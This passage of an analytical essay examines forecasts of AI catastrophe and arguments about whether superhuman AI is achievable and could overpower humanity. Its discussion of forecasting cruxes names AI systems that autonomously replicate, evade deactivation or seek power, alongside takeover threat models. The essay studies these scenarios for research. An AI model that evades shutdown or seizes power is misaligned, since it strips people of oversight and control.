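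The forecasts measure something narrower than AI takeover. Rosenberg and colleagues defined a catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people survive or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year. An AI that seized control and kept eight billion people comfortable would not count, and one concerned participant lowered their forecast because they had moved some probability from catastrophe to takeover. The forecasts also depend on what goals an AI would have. A participant could therefore accept that superhuman AI is achievable and could overpower humanity, yet still give a low forecast. The participants' answers about particular cruxes are more useful here than their overall forecasts.

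### How much an answer is worth

Participants and staff suggested about 250 cruxes. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for hour-long forecasts, nearly all due to resolve by 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened.

The researchers scored each crux by its value of information, which is how far learning the answer would move a person's forecast on average. They measure it as the mutual information between the crux and the outcome. This is the person's uncertainty about the outcome now, minus the average uncertainty that would remain once they knew the answer to the crux. For a probability *p*, the uncertainty is

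H(*p*) = −*p* log₁₀ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₁₀(1 − *p*),

which is zero when *p* is 0 or 1 and highest at 50%.

In their example, Alice thinks a catastrophe is 20% likely. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown, and if that happens she will put the risk at 28%. Her two possible future forecasts must average 20%, so if it doesn't happen she has to put the risk at

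(0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65 = 15.7%.

Her uncertainty now is H(0.20) = 0.2173. After she learns the answer it will on average be

0.35 × H(0.28) + 0.65 × H(0.157) = 0.35 × 0.2575 + 0.65 × 0.1887 = 0.2128.

The value of information is the difference, about 0.0045 in base-10 units. If she knew for certain whether the catastrophe would happen, that would remove the whole 0.2173, so the crux has 2.08% of the maximum value.

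That is low, yet typical of the concerned group's best cruxes. By the same measure, a test that an AI passes 70% of the time if a premise is true and 20% of the time if it is false scores about 19% of the maximum for somebody 60% confident in the premise. For the same person, a very hard test with pass rates of 10% and 1% scores about 3%. The score is expressed as a share of the maximum because people who are nearly certain have little left to learn. The maximum is 0.244 for somebody at 25% and 0.0034 for somebody at 0.1%.

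The table gives median answers for some of the cruxes, with the concerned group's figure first and the sceptics' second. The medians in a row can come from different people, so they don't have to average out the way Alice's do.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of it | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Share of maximum information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator finds that AI can replicate autonomously | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 22.8% / 0.1% | 1.35% / 0.90% |
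| Superforecasters' median for extinction from AI reaches 5% | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 16.7% / 0.02% | 0.43% / 1.15% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% | 32.4% / 0.1% | 2.43% / 0% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.2% | 18.9% / 0.12% | 2.04% / 0% |
| Superforecasters are 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% / 20% | 25% / 0.75% | 25% / 0.19% | 0% / 0.45% |
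| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% | 23.8% / 0.1% | 0.29% / 0% |

### The replication question

The crux expected to narrow the disagreement most was autonomous replication, an AI system's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and keep running without human help. Participants forecast whether, by December 31, 2030, "the ARC Evals project, or a project with similar objectives" would conclude that state-of-the-art AI models could "devise effective strategies for autonomous replication", "effectively acquire resources" and "successfully evade being deactivated when operating 'in the wild'". ARC Evals, now called METR, is an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Field trials are needed to determine whether current agents can do any of this.

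This crux bears more directly on the takeover premise than any other on the list, since an AI that people can switch off would struggle to overpower them. Pairing each sceptic with each concerned participant gives 121 pairs. Some version of this question reduced disagreement the most in 49 of them, and the next best question did so in only seven.

The median sceptic gave the event a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Many sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments about AI and wanted a demonstration, which the event would provide. The median concerned participant gave the event a 25% chance and would put the risk of catastrophe at 25% if it happened, the same as the group's starting median. Some of them would worry more because dangerous AI would have arrived sooner. One said she would worry less because the event would show that evaluators were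 good enough to catch such behaviour by 2030. Another expected both faster progress and a better response from governments, and didn't know which would affect the risk more.

Participants also disagreed about what would count. A sceptic would not take a "yes" very seriously, because the models might only just manage each of the three tasks, and because the question was about what they *could* do in the wild, so the answer could be "yes" even if no model had escaped or harmed anyone. A concerned participant said that their forecast varied "massively" with what would count as resisting shutdown. At one extreme, it could mean that when somebody turns off one copy, the others start a replacement on another rented server. At the other, it could mean breaking into guarded data centres and running across them undetected, which for people would take a team of skilled engineers.

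The vagueness matters because participants can give honest conditional forecasts about different events. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that someone who thinks AI is harmless may imagine a "yes" that meets the wording only technically, while someone who fears it may imagine a system holding out against a government. A question that specified who would be trying to shut the system down, with what resources and for how long, would reduce this problem, though participants would probably also think a "yes" by 2030 less likely.

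Their answers were also unstable. In the ten-minute version of the question, which was worded slightly differently from the hour-long version, the concerned group's median chance of a "yes" was 40%, and the median risk of catastrophe after a "no" was 12%. In the hour-long version, the figures were 25% and 22.8%. These differences are larger than most of the effects the study was designed to measure.

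### Why one answer closes so little of the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that learning whether evaluators find AI capable of replicating autonomously would remove about 5% of the disagreement between a typical pair. They calculate this for two participants they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, who is concerned, puts it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If evaluators find that AI can replicate autonomously, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, so the gap would widen to about 30.3 points. If they don't, Yael would drop to 19.4% and the gap would narrow to 19.2 points.

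Blake thinks a "yes" is 15% likely and Yael 31.5%. Averaging their odds gives 22.2%, so the expected gap is

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points,

which is about one point less than now. (The researchers' exact figure, 5.35%, comes from a logarithmic measure of disagreement, which they then convert to 1.22 points.)

The expected gap is 22.7 points, the same as today, using Yael's probability of 31.5%, and 20.9 points using Blake's 15%. By the rule Yudkowsky derived, Yael can't expect the answer to lower her own forecast. All the narrowing comes from Blake's belief that a "no" is more likely than Yael thinks.

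The same reasoning applies to any crux. If two people agree on how likely an event is, neither can expect that learning whether it happens will bring their forecasts closer in percentage points. A good crux is an event that people disagree about, but whose consequences they agree on. Rosenberg and colleagues give an imaginary example in which Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and under 1% likely if it doesn't. Their forecasts differ because Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob 44%. Learning whether it happens would remove 99% of their disagreement.

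Blake and Yael, by contrast, are only about 16 points apart on whether evaluators will find the ability, but they would be 30 points apart on what happens next if evaluators do find it. They would still disagree about what goals such a system would have, whether people would respond in time, and how hard it is to kill everyone.

The figure is low for other reasons too. The forecasts come due seventy years after 2030, and much could happen in between. The sceptics' forecasts also have little room to move, because Carlsmith's limit applies to how likely they are to change their minds by a large amount. The Forecasting Research Institute doubts that any single question would bring people with such different views much closer together, and has invited readers to find a better one. Several answers together might have a larger effect, but nobody asked participants how they would react to combinations.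 The effects may not simply add up, since an AI that could replicate itself would probably pass other tests too.

Some answers would push the groups further apart. The question with the largest such effect was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. Alignment is the study of how to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend. One concerned participant would lower her estimate from 30% to 15% if they did and raise it to 33.8% if they didn't. The sceptic paired with her would keep the same estimate either way and thought the researchers very unlikely to change their minds.

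### Agreement about capability, disagreement about power

Progress in AI's abilities was among the weakest cruxes. Learning whether AI could solve new mathematical problems by 2030 had no value for the median sceptic and 0.29% of the maximum value for the median concerned participant, and questions about coding scored little higher. Whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year, or whether AI would write published review articles and popular apps on its own, made no difference to the median participant in either group.

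The most likely explanation is that the two groups already agreed about what AI would be able to do. The median sceptic gave a 90% probability that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. This claim is weaker than the feasibility premise, which requires AI to be *far* better than the *best* humans, but it includes a deadline. For these 22 people, a disappointing decade in AI would be evidence that AI this capable will arrive later, but only weak evidence that it will never arrive.

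The two groups were much further apart on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, gaining as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median year was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three sceptics answering "never". So the sceptics expected a long gap between AI that outperforms people and AI that could dominate them. They expected a "long tail" of important tasks to go on needing humans, as has happened with self-driving cars. They also thought machines would be slow to match people at physical work, which matters for controlling things in the world. Many thought people might choose not to deploy powerful AI, or find it too expensive. The sceptics' median probability for that was 20.4%, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

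These reasons suggest observations that would count against the sceptics, such as robots doing skilled physical work or firms handing whole operations to AI. The researchers asked about robotics, but the median sceptic expected to learn almost nothing from the answer, perhaps because they spent only ten minutes on the question and thought the advance just 5% likely by 2030. In follow-up interviews, two sceptics said they would expect faster progress if AI could learn from sensory data as humans do, since they thought the gains from learning from text would run out.

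The strongest crux for the concerned group was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The group's median forecast was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, and every sceptic gave a lower probability than anyone in the concerned group. Ten of the 22 participants said that such growth would increase the risk of catastrophe, eight that it would reduce it, and four that it would make no difference. Those who said it would reduce the risk reasoned that growth this fast would show that people could control very powerful AI. Such growth would be strong evidence that superhuman AI is achievable, but its bearing on whether AI could overpower humanity is unclear.

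### What would reassure or alarm each group

Rosenberg and colleagues also list the events that would change each group's estimates most, however unlikely those events are. The concerned group would be most reassured by a solution to alignment that works in principle and that most people who had thought carefully about the problem accepted. They gave this a 5% chance, and it would cut their median risk from 25% to 2%. If three of the five researchers halved their estimates, the risk would drop to 6%. A language model that provably never described violence, whatever anyone typed, would bring it to 8%, because the proof would require understanding such models far better than anyone does now. An enforced international pause of at least six months in AI research would bring it to 9%.

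The sceptics' risk estimates had less room to fall. Their median would halve to 0.05% if companies' worldwide investment in AI dropped to a quarter of its 2021 level or less, and would fall to 0.09% after a six-month pause.

Progress on alignment would affect what goals an AI has, and a pause or a fall in investment would affect how soon anyone builds a superhuman one. None of these events would show that a superhuman AI would lose a conflict with people. A "no" on the replication question would lower the concerned group's median, but only to 22.8%. The group seems to have found the takeover premise hard to doubt on any evidence likely to arrive by 2030. They started from the view that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one appears, as large mammals did on most continents after humans arrived. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes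 slowly.

The sceptics were easier to alarm. Two incidents in which AI killed people, the second deadlier than the first, would raise their median risk estimate to 1.3%, though they put the chance of this happening at about 0.25%. An AI that deliberately swung a democratic election would have a similar effect. Either event would be evidence about whether AI has the ability and the intention to do harm, and the sceptics doubted that it had either.

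Each group said that the most informative event by 2030 would be a change of mind among people like themselves. The sceptics named superforecasters, and the concerned group named alignment researchers. This may be sensible, because people whose reasoning you trust have probably seen something new if they change their minds. But it doesn't specify what evidence would change those people's minds. One sceptic said that whether he followed the alignment researchers would depend on why they had changed their views.

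### Questions drawn from interviews

The institute also worked on a method for writing better questions, described in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). Between May 2022 and October 2023, the institute's researchers interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction (defined as a population below 5,000) by 2100, then named events at least 10% likely that would substantially change that estimate. The researchers wrote 75 forecasting questions based on the answers. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own estimates of the extinction risk.

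The researchers compared 13 of these questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in forty. Among later questions the difference was elevenfold, but there were too few to be sure of it. These ratios depend on how eight people, most of them unworried about extinction, expected to react. They also compare small numbers, since the best interview question reached 6.34% of the maximum score and the best popular one 0.28%.

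Few of the high-scoring questions test only whether superhuman AI is achievable or only whether it could overpower humanity. The highest-scoring question was whether AI would cause large numbers of deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffectual. The next was whether, by 2030, AI systems would do something like freeze the assets of 1% of a country's people for a year or keep 5% of its adults from voting. A badly designed benefits system could freeze those assets without being more capable than people. Another was whether developers would have to disable an expensive AI after it had sought power, which depends on the AI's motives as much as its skill. Two of the top five are closer to testing the claims themselves. One was about revenue from deep learning, the method behind current AI, which bears on whether present methods will keep improving. The other was whether anyone could make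 a pathogen able to cause extinction, which bears on what an AI could use against humanity.

Faster AI progress accounted for 36% of the topic labels on the interview questions, against 48% on the popular questions. Alignment and concrete harms together accounted for 40%, against 19%. The superforecasters' scores supported this shift away from capability. A popular question on whether machines would match human intelligence scored 0.14% of the maximum, and one on a well-known bet about the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, scored 0.27%. These forecasters judged that evidence that superhuman AI was coming would reveal almost nothing about the risk of extinction, which fits the sceptics' view that a long gap separates capability from power.

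### How the near-term forecasts have fared

Most of the 2023 cruxes won't resolve until 2030, but some of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions already have. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares 169 participants' forecasts on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, and finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the resolved questions covered AI, bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and nuclear weapons.

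Superforecasters in the tournament expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. An AI did so in July 2025, about ten years before the superforecasters' date and five before the experts'. This one question doesn't outweigh the overall tie in accuracy between the two groups.

A reader commenting on the institute's summary argued that if a long, complicated case for AI catastrophe fails to persuade clever people chosen for their predictive records, that is a strong sign that the case isn't good enough. His argument would be stronger if those people had gone on to predict better than the experts, but the two groups tied on these 38 questions. The results provide little evidence about the concerned group of 2023, because the organisers recruited most of its members separately. The questions also covered only a few years, and the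 superforecasters earned their reputation on even shorter ones. In one well-known series of competitions, the average question was open for 214 days.

Nobody yet knows whether participants will change their minds as they said they would, but McCaslin and colleagues plan to check once their questions begin to resolve in 2030. The collaboration offers one small hint. The concerned group's median risk estimate was 18% if governments regulated AI in a way that one of the hour-long questions specified, and 27.8% if they didn't. When politicians began to take AI risk seriously that spring, three of the group lowered their forecasts, one from 60% to 30%. This is the direction their answers implied, although they gave those answers in the same two months. If participants react differently in 2030 than they predicted, it will be hard to tell whether they failed to follow the evidence or misjudged,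 in ten minutes, how they would react to it.

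## Theoretical limits on superhuman performance

The participants in those studies were waiting for events, but a proof could settle questions that no event can. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians proved that no construction with compass and unmarked ruler can trisect every angle, which rules out any future method using only those tools. Several writers have offered proofs or physical arguments that might similarly refute one of the two premises. Most of these arguments establish a real limit, but they are less successful at showing that the limit is near human ability or that it applies to the problem an AI would actually face.

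### What a limit would have to show

To refute the claim that superhuman AI is achievable, a theoretical limit must apply to every machine people could build and cap performance close to the best that humans achieve. It must also allow for the human brain, a physical system that already performs at human level. The speed of light limits every computer, but light travels more than two million times faster than the fastest nerve signals, so that limit leaves plenty of room for machines to outperform people.

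Arguments from Gödel's incompleteness theorem fail because they would also rule out human intelligence. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) applies a limit of this kind to language models, but acknowledges that human reasoning is equally limited if it is also a finite formal system. Yudkowsky gives the usual reply in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He argues that anyone who claims human-level AI is impossible should explain why the argument doesn't rule out humans, and that anyone who claims superhuman AI is impossible should explain why humans can do so much more than chimpanzees.

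To refute the claim that superhuman AI could overpower humanity, a theoretical limit would have to cap the skills that decide a conflict. It would also have to constrain an AI running as many fast copies, since an AI whose best plan is no better than a good general's might still produce ten thousand such plans overnight.

### Learning to behave like a person

The most ambitious proof is in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024). They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. They assume that the engineer can collect error-free examples of situations and of what people do in them, can use any present or future learning method, and knows that a suitable program exists.

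They also set a very low standard for success. For a situation *s*, let *B*ₛ be the set of responses a person might give and *B* the set of all possible responses, so that a random guess is human-like with probability |*B*ₛ|/|*B*|. Dr. Ingenia needs only a reasonable chance of finding a program *A* for which

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*),

where *n* is the length of the description of the situation. The margin ε(*n*) can be tiny, provided that it doesn't shrink faster than 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d*.

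The proof works by contradiction, starting from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets a supply of examples, each a string of bits with a yes-or-no label, and a promise that either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to say which is true. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that no one knows how to solve quickly. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

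Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Somebody could give it the puzzle's examples as if they were situations and behaviour, train several programs, test each on new examples and keep the best. If that program beat chance, a good program would exist, and otherwise almost certainly none would. This would solve the puzzle quickly, so Dr. Ingenia cannot have such a method. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, so they dispute the claim that present or foreseeable methods will succeed, not the weaker claim that success is possible in principle.

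Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the problem lies in the proof's step from people to the puzzle. The method in the proof must handle whatever examples the puzzle supplies, while a real engineer's method must handle only human behaviour, which is full of structure. Chess players, for instance, obey the rules of chess, which excludes most conceivable behaviour. The proof establishes that no fast method can learn from every possible source of examples, which computer scientists have known in outline since the 1980s.

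The mathematics does not refer to people, so Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection that neural networks had learned to classify well by 2012. The result is an equally good proof that neural networks cannot learn to classify these photographs well. The same kind of substitution would "prove" that no computer can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

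A limit that holds in the worst case may not hold in typical cases. Guerzhoy compares this to satisfiability problems, which ask whether some choice of true and false values meets a list of conditions. They are NP-hard in general but easy when each condition involves only two variables. Showing that human behaviour is one of the hard cases would take a separate proof, based on an exact mathematical definition of human behaviour that nobody has. A defender of the limit might say that people can follow any procedure with pen and paper, including encryption, and that no learner could predict the output without the key. Guerzhoy replies that this is true but uninteresting, since anyone can make a learning problem impossible by withholding the information needed to solve it.

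Human brains are also evidence against the stronger reading of the theorem. A child learns to behave like a person in under twenty years from a modest number of examples, so every newborn has a starting structure that makes the problem manageable. This does not show that engineers will find such a structure, and Guerzhoy allows that they may never do so. He also says that he has not proved that human behaviour is learnable.

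Van Rooij and colleagues predict that AI trained on human data will be wrong "in exponentially many situations" and that rigorous tests will expose these errors. But their standard for success is only slightly better than chance, and language models predict the next word of unfamiliar human writing far better than chance. They respond to apparent successes by saying that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is "not testing it critically enough", and if they always give that answer, no success can count against their claim. They could fix this by describing in advance a series of increasingly complex situations in which a model's answers should become no better than guesses.

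Even a sound version of the theorem would limit how well AI can imitate people, but superhuman AI only has to outperform them. A program can surpass people at designing a protein without behaving like a biochemist. The theorem is therefore weak evidence against the claim that superhuman AI is achievable.

### Limits on improving oneself

Other theorists accept that machines may reach human level and argue that they will not then race ahead by redesigning themselves. Benthall starts from Bostrom's model of such a race, in which

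d*I*/d*t* = *O* / *R*.

Here *I* is the system's intelligence, *O* the effort going into improving it, and *R* its resistance to improvement. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence while resistance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall points out that resistance might grow too, because a system would make the easy improvements first. If resistance grows linearly with intelligence, intelligence eventually increases by a roughly constant amount per unit of time. For example, if a system starts at *I* = 1 with *O* = *I*, its intelligence after ten units of time is about 22,000 when *R* = 1, but about 9 when *R* = 1 + *I*.

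Benthall then asks how resistant prediction would be to improvement. He picks this skill because hacking requires predicting computers and manipulation requires predicting people. An ideal predictor starts with a prior, its initial probabilities for the possible explanations, and updates them on data by Bayes' rule, as the person in the 60% example did. A system can do this more accurately until its calculations are perfect, and faster up to the limit of its hardware. Benthall argues that it can't choose a better prior intelligently, because any information about which prior was better would be data. Better data is the only improvement without an obvious bound, and the system has to get it from the outside world.

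None of this shows how far today's systems, or people, are from the limits. A perfect Bayesian calculation might be enormously better than anything a brain does. The MIRI reply calls the mistake of overlooking this "bounded, therefore harmless", and gives the example of a supernova, which isn't infinitely hot but would still kill anyone in a fireproof suit. The point about priors also depends partly on what counts as learning from data. Engineers have greatly improved image recognition by building into their networks assumptions about images that earlier experiments had shown to help. An AI could do the same, and Benthall would classify it as learning from data.

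Benthall calls his argument "not a decisive argument" and grants, for the sake of discussion, that a sufficiently intelligent system could dominate the world. He casts doubt only on a sudden leap by an AI that gets no new hardware or data, and companies are currently eager to buy both. Developers could test this narrower claim by fixing the hardware and data, letting an AI repeatedly rewrite its own training code, and measuring the gain from each round. Benthall's model implies that the gains will dwindle towards nothing, so steady or rising gains over many rounds would count against it. Whether AI research as a whole gives diminishing returns is a different question, which depends on measured trends.

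François Chollet, who later designed the ARC puzzles, reached a similar conclusion in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so nobody can increase it without limit by improving the brain alone, just as nobody can speed up a factory by speeding up its conveyor belt alone. He noted that children who grow up in the wild don't acquire human intelligence. But he also wrote that civilisation as a whole "will create superhuman AI". He therefore denied that such a machine would quickly build a better one, or that great intelligence brings proportionate power.

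Part of his case rests on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of solving problems beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies with a coin that may be biased. A simple rule, due to Laplace, is that after *M* heads and *N* tails the chance of heads on the next toss is

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

After four heads and no tails, the rule gives heads a probability of 5/6. If the coin really lands heads 73% of the time, the rule's estimate gets close to 73% within a couple of hundred tosses, and if the coin is fair, the rule predicts almost as well as someone who knew it was fair. The rule would be useless in a world without patterns, and most of the worlds the theorem averages over have none. Our world has patterns, and a method that finds many kinds of them is general in the sense that matters. Guerzhoy makes the same kind of objection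 to the intractability proof.

Chollet also argued that if intelligence were decisive, people with extraordinary IQs would have solved every outstanding problem and taken over the world. Yudkowsky answers that nobody has had a brain a hundred times the normal size or ten thousand times the normal speed. The mathematician John von Neumann would have lived much the same life whether or not a mind a hundred times larger than his could achieve vastly more, so his life is almost no evidence either way.

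AlphaGo Zero, the successor to AlphaGo, is a direct counterexample to Chollet's claim in one field. No human could invent the strategy of Go alone and then beat the masters, but AlphaGo Zero did so after three days of playing against itself. It could, however, simulate the Go board perfectly. Chollet's claim is harder to dismiss where nobody can simulate the environment, as in most of politics and much of biology. In those fields, the claim implies that an AI will learn no faster than it can gather evidence from the world, and that extra thinking time will soon stop helping. Researchers can test this by giving an AI more and more time on problems while holding its access to new experiments fixed.

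### Limits on foresight

Plans usually depend on predictions, so limits on prediction might protect people from a superhuman opponent. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson look for such limits in chaos theory. In a chaotic system, a small uncertainty grows exponentially until reliable prediction becomes impossible. Weather simulations, for example, beat historical averages for about ten days and do worse than them after that.

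Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the width of an atom has grown to the width of a disk, since 5¹² is about 244 million. Measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by only log 1000 / log 5, or about four bounces. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from measuring both position and speed exactly, so this limit applies to every possible mind.

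Chaos is a stronger candidate for a limit on superhuman performance than the others, at least for the things it covers. Heninger and Johnson think that chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. But AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) calls the strong version of this claim, that nobody could reliably predict a person far ahead, clearly false. For example, most people will sleep tonight and go to work on Monday. Chaos might also make a faithful computer copy of a brain much harder to build, which would close one route to human-level AI but leave the others open.

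An AI would not need to predict everything to overpower humanity. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *You can't predict a game of pinball* objected that the ball's unpredictability doesn't tell us how skilled a player can become. Good players find ways to keep the ball under control. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, also on LessWrong, similarly argued that a capable planner would choose plans that don't depend on anything unpredictable. For example, an army doesn't need to forecast the weather three weeks ahead if it can wait for a clear morning. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that the limits on prediction are real but denies that they would save humanity.

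Chaos theory implies that, beyond a certain horizon, forecasts from more powerful systems should be no better than forecasts from simple rules, however much computing power is added. If AI kept improving on the best long-range forecasts of a system, that system would be less chaotic than people had thought. If AI failed to improve on them, that would show a limit on forecasting, but it would rule out only the takeover scenarios that rely on long-range foresight.

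The Harvard computer scientists Barak and Edelman built a fuller argument on the same idea in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). They assume that somebody will build AI far superior to people in many fields, but argue that it would face humans equipped with "short-term" AI tools. These tools would write software, design machines and find security flaws, and people could check their work piece by piece. They argue that an AI with long-term goals would have a decisive advantage only if its long-term strategy were much better than that of humans with such tools. They expect superior intelligence to help least with long-term strategy, because the future of a world full of interacting people is so hard to predict. They expect a company run entirely by AI to have little, if any, advantage over one with a human chief executive and AI engineers.

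Barak and Edelman cite scores from the Swedish army's entrance tests. Doctors scored on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees about 0.85, although the executives earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to running a large organisation, firms would recruit leaders from the top 0.1%, three standard deviations above the mean.

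This is weak evidence about machines because the whole comparison lies within the narrow range of human ability, the same objection Yudkowsky made to Chollet. In the same figures, executives' scores rise with firm size, from 0.4 standard deviations above the mean at the smallest firms in the table to 0.6 and then 0.85. Either larger firms find intelligence more useful in a leader or they can be more selective.

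Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that teams of a human and a chess program regularly beat programs playing alone in the 1990s and 2000s. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since the much stronger AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human no longer helped. Barak and Edelman expect real-world strategy to be different because the real world is much less predictable than chess. A reader replied under the essay that the AI needs only one course of action where deep planning gives it an advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every such course.

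Skeptics have a second reason to doubt that AI will plan well over long periods. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards, and if the reward comes only at the end of a long task, any earlier mistake can wipe it out. With a 1% chance of a dead end at each step, 37% of attempts survive 100 steps, but only about 4 in 100,000 survive 1,000. Developers can reduce this problem by rewarding progress along the way, so it doesn't prove that long-term planning is impossible. The argument implies that the length of task AI can complete should stop growing at some point, which researchers can test because they measure that length.

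Unlike most sceptics, Barak and Edelman name research that would bear on whether they are right, namely how noise and unpredictability change the gains from making a learning system larger. If larger systems kept their lead over smaller ones as the environment became noisier and the horizon longer, their argument would lose its main support. War games and business simulations could test the rest by pitting AI systems against people with equally good AI tools over increasingly long campaigns. The takeover premise would become less probable if the AI's lead shrank as the campaigns lengthened, while a steady or growing lead would count against their thought experiment about the two companies.

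### Room above the best humans

Theory does not settle how much better than people anything could be, but researchers have measured this in some fields. Heninger and Johnson note that there can be little room to improve on human performance for two reasons. A task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or so hard that nobody can do it well.

Chess turned out to have a great deal of room. Players have Elo ratings, which they gain or lose according to their results. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, gives 2882 as the highest rating any person has reached, by Magnus Carlsen, and more than 3600 for the best programs. The Elo formula turns a gap of 718 points into an expected score of

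1 / (1 + 10^(718/400)) = 1.6%

for Carlsen, or fewer than two points from 100 games, nearly all of them from draws. The gap is almost as large as the one between a beginner at 1000 and a strong club player at 1800. The figure is approximate, because the programs earn their ratings mostly against one another.

AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol, according to the news site Mind Matters (2021), quoting *Quanta Magazine*. The best human and the first machine to beat him were therefore both far below the ceiling. But in the same article the computer scientist Pedro Domingos calls games "a very, very unusual thing", partly because both players can see every piece. A program can also replay a position any number of times, which nobody can do with a negotiation or an epidemic. Even sceptics should expect machines to do best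 at such games, so large margins there are little evidence of how machines would perform in other fields.

Some games leave almost no room for skill. Every bet on a roulette wheel with a single zero loses 2.7% of the stake on average, however skilled the player. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move at random with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent, including a superintelligence. So the weaker side in a conflict can sometimes limit the stronger side's advantage by acting at random. This works only when all the random choices are reasonably good, and most conflicts aren't so symmetrical.

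Forecasting probably lies in between. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, given all the information anyone could have. Forecasters often score themselves by the squared error of their probabilities, where lower is better. On average, someone who says 50% will score 0.25, someone who says 60% will score 0.22, and a perfect forecaster who says 70% will score 0.21. A decent forecaster who says 60% has already made three-quarters of the possible improvement over saying 50%. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who studied superforecasters, accordingly advises people to focus on questions of middling difficulty, where effort improves forecasts most.

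It is hard to tell how close the best human forecasters are to that limit. Superforecasters and experts tied in the 2022 tournament, which could mean that both groups were near the limit or that both were equally far from it. Both expected an AI to win olympiad gold years later than it did, which suggests they had some room to improve. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained forecasters, which implies that little room remains. To find out, researchers could give the same new questions to a series of increasingly powerful systems built in different ways. If the systems all converge on the same score, and extra computing no longer improves it, that score is probably close to the limit.

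Chollet has since restated his view in terms of a ceiling. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, quotes him as saying that intelligence is a conversion ratio with an "optimality bound". Chollet compares raising it to making a ball rounder: once the ball is round enough, further work hardly matters. Towell thinks Chollet is mostly wrong. Human chess players, at least, were much further from optimal than they looked.

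### If low ceilings were common

Low performance ceilings would threaten the feasibility premise because it claims that AI can become "far better" than people at "nearly all" kinds of work. If researchers tested twenty kinds of work and found that in twelve the best possible performance was only slightly above the best human's, the premise would be false even if an AI reached all twenty ceilings and outperformed every person at everything. No other evidence of this kind would come closer to a refutation. The researchers would have to show that the tasks, not current methods, set the twelve ceilings, either with a mathematical argument, as in roulette, or with evidence that many different methods had converged on them. They would also have to decide whether doing equally good work a thousand times faster counts as "far better". If it does, low ceilings on quality would weaken the premise much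 less.

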